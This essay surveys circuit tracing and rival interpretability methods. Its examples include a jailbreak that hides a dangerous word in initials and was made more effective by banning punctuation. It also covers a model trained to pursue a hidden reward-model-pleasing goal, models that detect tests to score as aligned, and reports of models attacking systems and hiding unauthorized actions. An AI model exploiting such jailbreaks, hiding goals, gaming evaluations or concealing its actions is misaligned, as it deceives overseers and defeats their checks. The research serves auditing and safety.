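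*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar argument from later Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. That task is next-token prediction, but the essay argues that the process inside the model doesn't look like it. It compares this to a person solving a maths problem, who follows mathematical steps and has no sense of predicting anything.

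Sceptics can accept the same experiments and draw a different conclusion. Training will tend to produce features for "rabbit" if they help a model predict the end of a rhyming line, and it will tend to produce features shared by several languages if they also help prediction. Neither result requires the model to understand poetry or to think in any language. The addition result fits the sceptics' view particularly well, because combining a rough estimate with a memorised table of digits looks more like a collection of tricks than an understanding of arithmetic.

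Christopher Mims made a skeptical case in the Wall Street Journal in April 2025, under the headline "We Now Know How AI 'Thinks'—and It's Barely Thinking at All". Drawing on other interpretability research, he reported the view that models accumulate huge "bags of heuristics" instead of building efficient models of the world. One of the researchers he quoted, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, pointed to a controversy over what the models are doing and the human terms used to describe them.

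Olah told Perrigo that the debate is polarised partly because people lack "productive language" for it, and that they fundamentally want to ask about mechanism. Batson similarly told VentureBeat that the work turns almost philosophical questions, such as whether models think or plan, into concrete scientific ones. This has partly worked for the 36+59 example, since both sides can accept the account of two parallel paths but still disagree about whether that is thinking.

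## Is circuit tracing the most promising route to understanding models?

People who accept the account of how Haiku adds 36 and 59 can still disagree about whether circuit tracing deserves more effort than other methods, partly because they have different ideas of what it is for. Someone investigating one strange answer needs ideas about its cause. A company that wants to catch misbehaviour in millions of conversations needs a reliable detector that takes little compute. Some researchers still hope for a complete account of everything a network does.

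### The case for tracing

A probe can check with little effort whether a model represents Texas on the Dallas prompt, but researchers would train one only if they already suspected that it does. Lindsey and colleagues expect that forming the hypothesis will often be the hardest step, particularly as models become more capable. Researchers don't have to name the concept in advance to build an attribution graph.

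They also argue that hard guesses and slow tests make each other worse, because every wrong guess costs a full test. Suppose a graph takes 1.5 hours to read, in the middle of their estimate of one to two hours, one prompt in four gives an insight, and failed attempts take as long as successful ones. The average cost is then

1.5 hours / 0.25 = 6 hours per insight

If it takes four hours to collect examples and train a probe for each guess, tracing is faster unless the first guess is right. This comparison leaves out the work of training the CLT and of testing the hypothesis drawn from the graph. It also assumes that any prompt will do, but an auditor who has to explain one particular answer can't switch to another prompt, and will learn little three times out of four. Anthropic's announcement gave a less favourable estimate of a few hours, and that was for prompts of only tens of words. The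 method would have to improve before anyone could apply it to the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning.

The jailbreak that hides a dangerous word in the initials of other words is a good example of a graph leading to a new prediction. Haiku starts to comply and refuses only at the beginning of its second sentence. In the graph, features for the start of a sentence help to promote "However", the first word of the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues reasoned that Haiku might refuse later if it had no sentence breaks. When they told it not to use punctuation, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. The idea for this test came from the graph, although running it didn't require looking inside the model.

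The graph's explanation was nevertheless incomplete. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features with attention frozen, Haiku mostly dropped the "However" and refused directly. When they let attention change, it kept complying. The important effect therefore depended on changes in attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed. The graph identified the right features, which is enough for a hypothesis, but it did not show how they worked.

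Another advantage of circuit tracing is that critics can measure its faults. Error nodes, replacement scores and perturbation tests give numbers that a better method would have to improve on, and researchers can test each proposed step in the original model.

### A model with a hidden goal

The study of a model with a hidden goal comes closest to showing that graphs could help with safety. Marks and colleagues had trained the model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases and penalised it for mentioning them. They held back other biases as a test, and the model exploited these too, although they had never rewarded it for doing so.

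Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model, using ordinary training text and the invented documents but none of the later examples of biased behaviour. The bias feature was active in all 100 test dialogues, but in only 1 of 100 when the researchers kept the same questions and removed the dialogue format. They had not expected the format alone to activate it. The model appeared to have tied the biases to the assistant's character, so the feature was active even when no bias was relevant.

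They then suppressed this feature and others related to the biases:

| Behaviour | Rewarded in training? | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | no | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling someone who asked about law schools to call 9-1-1 if they see a crime | no | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same person to vote | yes | 56% | 0% |
| Naming the best one-word ingredient for soup | yes | "Chocolate" | "vegetables" |

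The first two rows are the most interesting because the same features influenced behaviours the model had never practised. This is evidence of a general tendency to please reward models rather than a collection of separate habits.

The soup example is the study's best argument for tracing. The graph shows only a weak path from the bias features to the chocolate answer, whereas a researcher who saw only the intervention would conclude that those features caused it. Features active on ordinary recipes promote "chocolate" more strongly, and they do so independently of the bias features. Training had apparently built a direct habit alongside the general goal. An engineer who removed only the goal might leave the habit in place, and a detector for the bias features would not reveal it.

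However, the researchers knew in advance what the goal was, which biases to look for, which features would be relevant and which prompts would produce the behaviour. The experiment shows that tracing can help explain how a known goal affects answers, but it doesn't test whether tracing can find an unknown one.

Marks and colleagues ran a test of that kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The teams investigating the model did not know what they were looking for, as co-author Jermyn explained in a summary on LessWrong. Three of the four teams found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data. A similar contest could measure what attribution graphs add by giving some teams the features and the graphs, and others the same features without the connections between them.

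### Later investigations

Anthropic kept using the method after the 2025 papers. In one later study, researchers told Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. With no role, or as a graduate student, it gave the correct answer, 3√3. The researchers used attribution graphs to propose a circuit that contributes to the change. The example is small, but a model that shows an ability in one role but not another is a problem for anyone testing what models can do.

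The connections in a graph can also help researchers choose which features to steer. Many of the dozens of features active on a text have little effect when amplified. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (2026), report that a feature's links to later parts of the model help predict whether amplifying it will change the model's behaviour. They mention that they routinely assemble features into attribution graphs, but they present this finding as preliminary.

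Both examples come from the company that developed the method, and in both the graph helped researchers who already had a behaviour to study.

### The field's record

Another way to judge circuit tracing is by the results of earlier methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, call the returns from more than a decade of work "roughly nonexistent". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, and has criticised the field for years.

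Skeptics cite five exciting results that later disappointed. Three involved pictures of what neurons respond to, saliency maps, and neurons in BERT that seemed to change meaning between datasets. In the fourth, Google DeepMind researchers spent months looking for the circuit behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They found relevant parts, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The most recent involved sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

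The record is less uniform than this list implies. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised parts of the network, but some types of map did change in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, and so passed. The list also leaves out attribution graphs, although the two Anthropic papers had appeared seven weeks earlier. Circuit tracing addresses the complaint about Chinchilla, since it can cut months of work to hours. The failure of sparse autoencoders is more worrying for circuit tracing, because CLT features come from similar training.

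Hendrycks and Hiscott also give a theoretical reason for the disappointments. Large models are complex systems, like the weather, and meteorologists don't forecast by following individual molecules. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. They argue that compressing a model that much loses the long tail of unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

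This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but an attribution graph describes only one answer. Most of the information stored in a model is irrelevant to naming the capital of Texas. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Researchers can trace an unusual prompt separately, but when they traced the prompt that used scrambled letters to request a password-stealing macro, error nodes hid almost everything of interest.

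Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. They report using the method to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. It competes with circuit tracing more as a way to control models than as a way to explain them, since someone can make a model more honest without learning why it gave a particular false answer.

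### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that this goal still feels "far out of reach" and that partial understanding has produced the field's useful results.

Their main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a misalignment rate of 0% in Anthropic's alignment tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's internal state on prompts suggesting a test and on prompts suggesting a real user, and took the difference. When they subtracted this difference during the evaluation, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, stressed in a talk how simple the method was. He says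 in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the search for near-complete understanding contributed nothing to it.

The team had also learned from its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it tried to rebuild models' activity more accurately from fewer features, without knowing what level of accuracy would be useful. It learned more from proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for goals that researchers can't yet test directly. For example, the team had expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to cope better with new kinds of data, but for the most part it did not.

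Researchers working on replacement scores for CLTs could make the same mistake. A rise from 0.61 to 0.80 is an improvement, but an auditor with the better graphs might not catch more problems. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and to try complicated ones only after those have failed. Circuit tracing is complicated, so under this advice it would be a last resort.

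They don't say that ambitious work should stop, and they concede it might succeed with more time. But according to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

One reader replied that this way of choosing projects would steer people away from important science, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone restricted themselves to plans likely to succeed within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related complaint about the choice of tests. If interpretability always has to beat simpler methods on a benchmark, only work that wins benchmarks will survive, even if other work would have taught researchers more about the model.

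Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, defended the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a few days after the DeepMind announcement. He argues that such understanding is most valuable when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. For example, an aligned model and one only pretending to be aligned might give identical answers in every test. He compares understanding the mechanism to using a proper debugger on a program instead of printing a few values and guessing.

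Gao is right that some questions require knowledge of mechanisms, and Sonnet 4.5's perfect score shows how misleading behaviour can be. But his argument is for understanding mechanisms in general, not for using attribution graphs to do it. He prefers to train models whose circuits are simple from the start, and a researcher could agree with him completely and still think CLTs will not lead to that understanding.

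### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

A year later, the team that had developed circuit tracing changed direction too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. This describes the programme behind the 2025 papers, on which Jack Lindsey was a lead author. The team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

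Lindsey attributes the change partly to changes in the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People who monitor models by reading what they write may therefore miss more. Researchers also need to find out why Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

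The other reason is how well the methods have worked. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has proved practical. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main protection.

The update is strong evidence against the view that circuit tracing is the most promising route to safer models in the near future, because the group with the most experience of the method has put its effort elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the long term, since urgency would be a reason to change direction even if full understanding were possible in ten years. The change also fits what Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025, that they would quite likely move on to significantly different methods.

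Some of the new work could still involve circuits. People investigating an incident want to know which parts of the context led the model to act as it did, and attribution graphs are designed for questions like this. Length makes this difficult, because a record of an AI agent breaking into a computer system can be many thousands of tokens long.

### Tools for finding hypotheses

Natural language autoencoders now compete with circuit tracing as a way to suggest explanations that researchers had not already thought of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to describe an internal state in words, and the other learns to rebuild the state from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out important information scores badly.

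During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked the case studies with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents assigned to find what was wrong with deliberately misaligned models. The agents did better with it than with the alternatives tested, and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data. Attribution graphs have no comparable result in uncovering a model's unknown goal.

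The descriptions have a serious weakness, however. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that the copy writing them can make things up, and that nobody can trace a sentence back to the part of the internal state that produced it. Accurate reconstruction doesn't fully solve this, because the second copy can learn to ignore invented details mixed in with the right information. A wrong label in an attribution graph is easier to investigate, since a reader can look up the texts that activate the feature.

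The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is another way to read intermediate steps. It estimates how small changes to the state at a middle layer would affect the output, averages these estimates over many token positions, and uses the average to translate the state into concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts internal states into clusters, makes a separate estimate for each, and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readings. This version still produces a single matrix per layer, and it revealed the intermediate concepts that models use in their reasoning better than two earlier versions did.

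On the Dallas prompt, a lens like this might reveal "Texas" within seconds and without a transcoder. But neither the lens nor a written description would show that "Texas" came from "Dallas", or how much it contributed to "Austin". The newer tools are probably better than graphs when the main purpose is to find out which concepts were present, because they are faster and easier to read. Graphs are most useful for questions about connections, as with the two separate causes of the chocolate answer.

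Circuit tracing's advantage of not requiring researchers to guess the mechanism first may also shrink. Lindsey and colleagues expected in 2025 that AI would help generate hypotheses and test them automatically, which would make simpler methods more competitive. If an AI agent can propose a hundred explanations and train a probe for each overnight, the six hours per insight in the earlier calculation will seem slow. But agents can read graphs too, and they could still miss a mechanism that isn't among their hundred guesses.

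### Tools for monitoring

Circuit tracing is a poor choice for watching a model in everyday use. Each graph explains a single token. At the five cents that Patel and colleagues estimate for labelling a small graph, an answer of 500 tokens would cost $25 to label in full. A linear probe needs one short calculation per token:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the model's internal state, and w₁ to wₙ and b are weights learned from labelled examples. The monitor raises an alarm when the score is high enough. Computing the score for a state of 5,000 numbers takes about 5,000 multiplications, a tiny fraction of what the model performs to produce a token.

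Probes also do well in direct comparisons. Nanda reports that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but performed worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. This is the clearest evidence that the best tool depends on the task. Nanda's comparison covers autoencoders, but a CLT feature used as a detector would also have to be compared with probes.

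In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared several methods with the model's own neurons, which need no extra training. They chose neurons by looking at the passages where each was most active and at what it contributed to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

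Labelled examples are useful, but none exist for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. Circuit tracing can help to supply them by suggesting hypotheses. A graph might lead researchers to an unexpected feature, and they could then train a probe on the passages that activate it most strongly. Circuit tracing would then contribute to monitoring without being run on live conversations.

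### Towards a complete explanation

If the goal is a complete explanation, the most direct rival to circuit tracing is parameter decomposition, which divides up the model's weights instead of imitating its activity. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one direction in its input, v, and writes one direction, u, to its output. An extra term holds the remainder, so the terms always add up to the original weights. Training favors decompositions in which only a few terms matter on any given input. It also includes an adversary that partly removes the supposedly unimportant terms in whatever combination damages the output most. If the output stays nearly the same, those terms were probably unimportant.

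These parts come from the model's own weights, so they should be less prone to the shortcuts that a transcoder can learn. The approach also works on attention layers, where Bushnaq and colleagues found computations spread over several attention heads.

The researchers compared their method with single-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model. With standard training, their method gave a better trade-off between the number of active parts and reconstruction accuracy. The parts were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, and a single concept was less likely to be split among several of them. The researchers also rewrote part of the model by hand, which changed its predictions about emotions as intended.

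Parameter decomposition did better than CLTs on the points that matter most for a complete explanation. But the people who developed it ran the comparison, and the model they used had only four layers and 67 million parameters. Researchers have applied CLTs to a commercial model, while nobody yet knows whether parameter decomposition will work at that size.

Weight-sparse models are a more radical approach because they are designed from the start to be understood. Gao and colleagues reported circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar performance, but estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. No company could accept that much extra computation for a leading model, and studying a new sparse model can't directly show why an existing one misbehaved. Later tests also found some of the pruned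 circuits unfaithful. The approach is therefore more promising as a way to study small examples of complete mechanisms than as a replacement for tracing.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata challenges the need for transcoders. He argues that people can understand most neurons directly, without a second network to untangle them. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found what became a standard example of superposition, an image model's car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. If this were superposition, we would expect later neurons to recover the car feature from that group. Cammarata now says that none do, and that he and Olah misread the circuit.

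He offers a different explanation for neurons that seem to have several meanings. During training, a neuron develops new meanings from an existing one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its meanings were unrelated.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts the two directions of a neuron's activity as separate cases. He estimates that about 90% of the cases examined had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two results are not directly comparable, because the models, tools and criteria have all changed since then. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis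 and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Researchers met the essay with both praise and scepticism, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in it. Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, also conclude that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. However, a 2025 comparison by Ameisen and colleagues found both types of transcoder clearly more interpretable than neurons. The disagreement will be hard to settle until someone applies the same criteria to neurons and transcoder features in the same recent model.

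Even if most neurons are easy to name, graphs made from them could be too large to read easily. testingthewaters summarises a related result from Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In a model with 500,000 neurons, the remaining 8% would be 40,000 neurons per token, compared with Haiku's 235 active features. Pruning would help, since many of those neurons would have little influence on any one answer, but a researcher would again have to decide what to leave out.

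If Cammarata is right, researchers would have to give up transcoders in circuit tracing, but they might still be able to use attribution graphs. Arora and colleagues have already traced the Dallas question through Llama's neurons, and Bushnaq and colleagues build attribution graphs from parts of the weights. Both groups still trace influence back from an answer, prune what seems unimportant and test the rest by intervention. The dispute is mainly about which units to put in the graph. Researchers could settle much of it by tracing the same prompts in one open model with each kind of unit, using each graph to predict the effects of a set of interventions, and counting the correct predictions.
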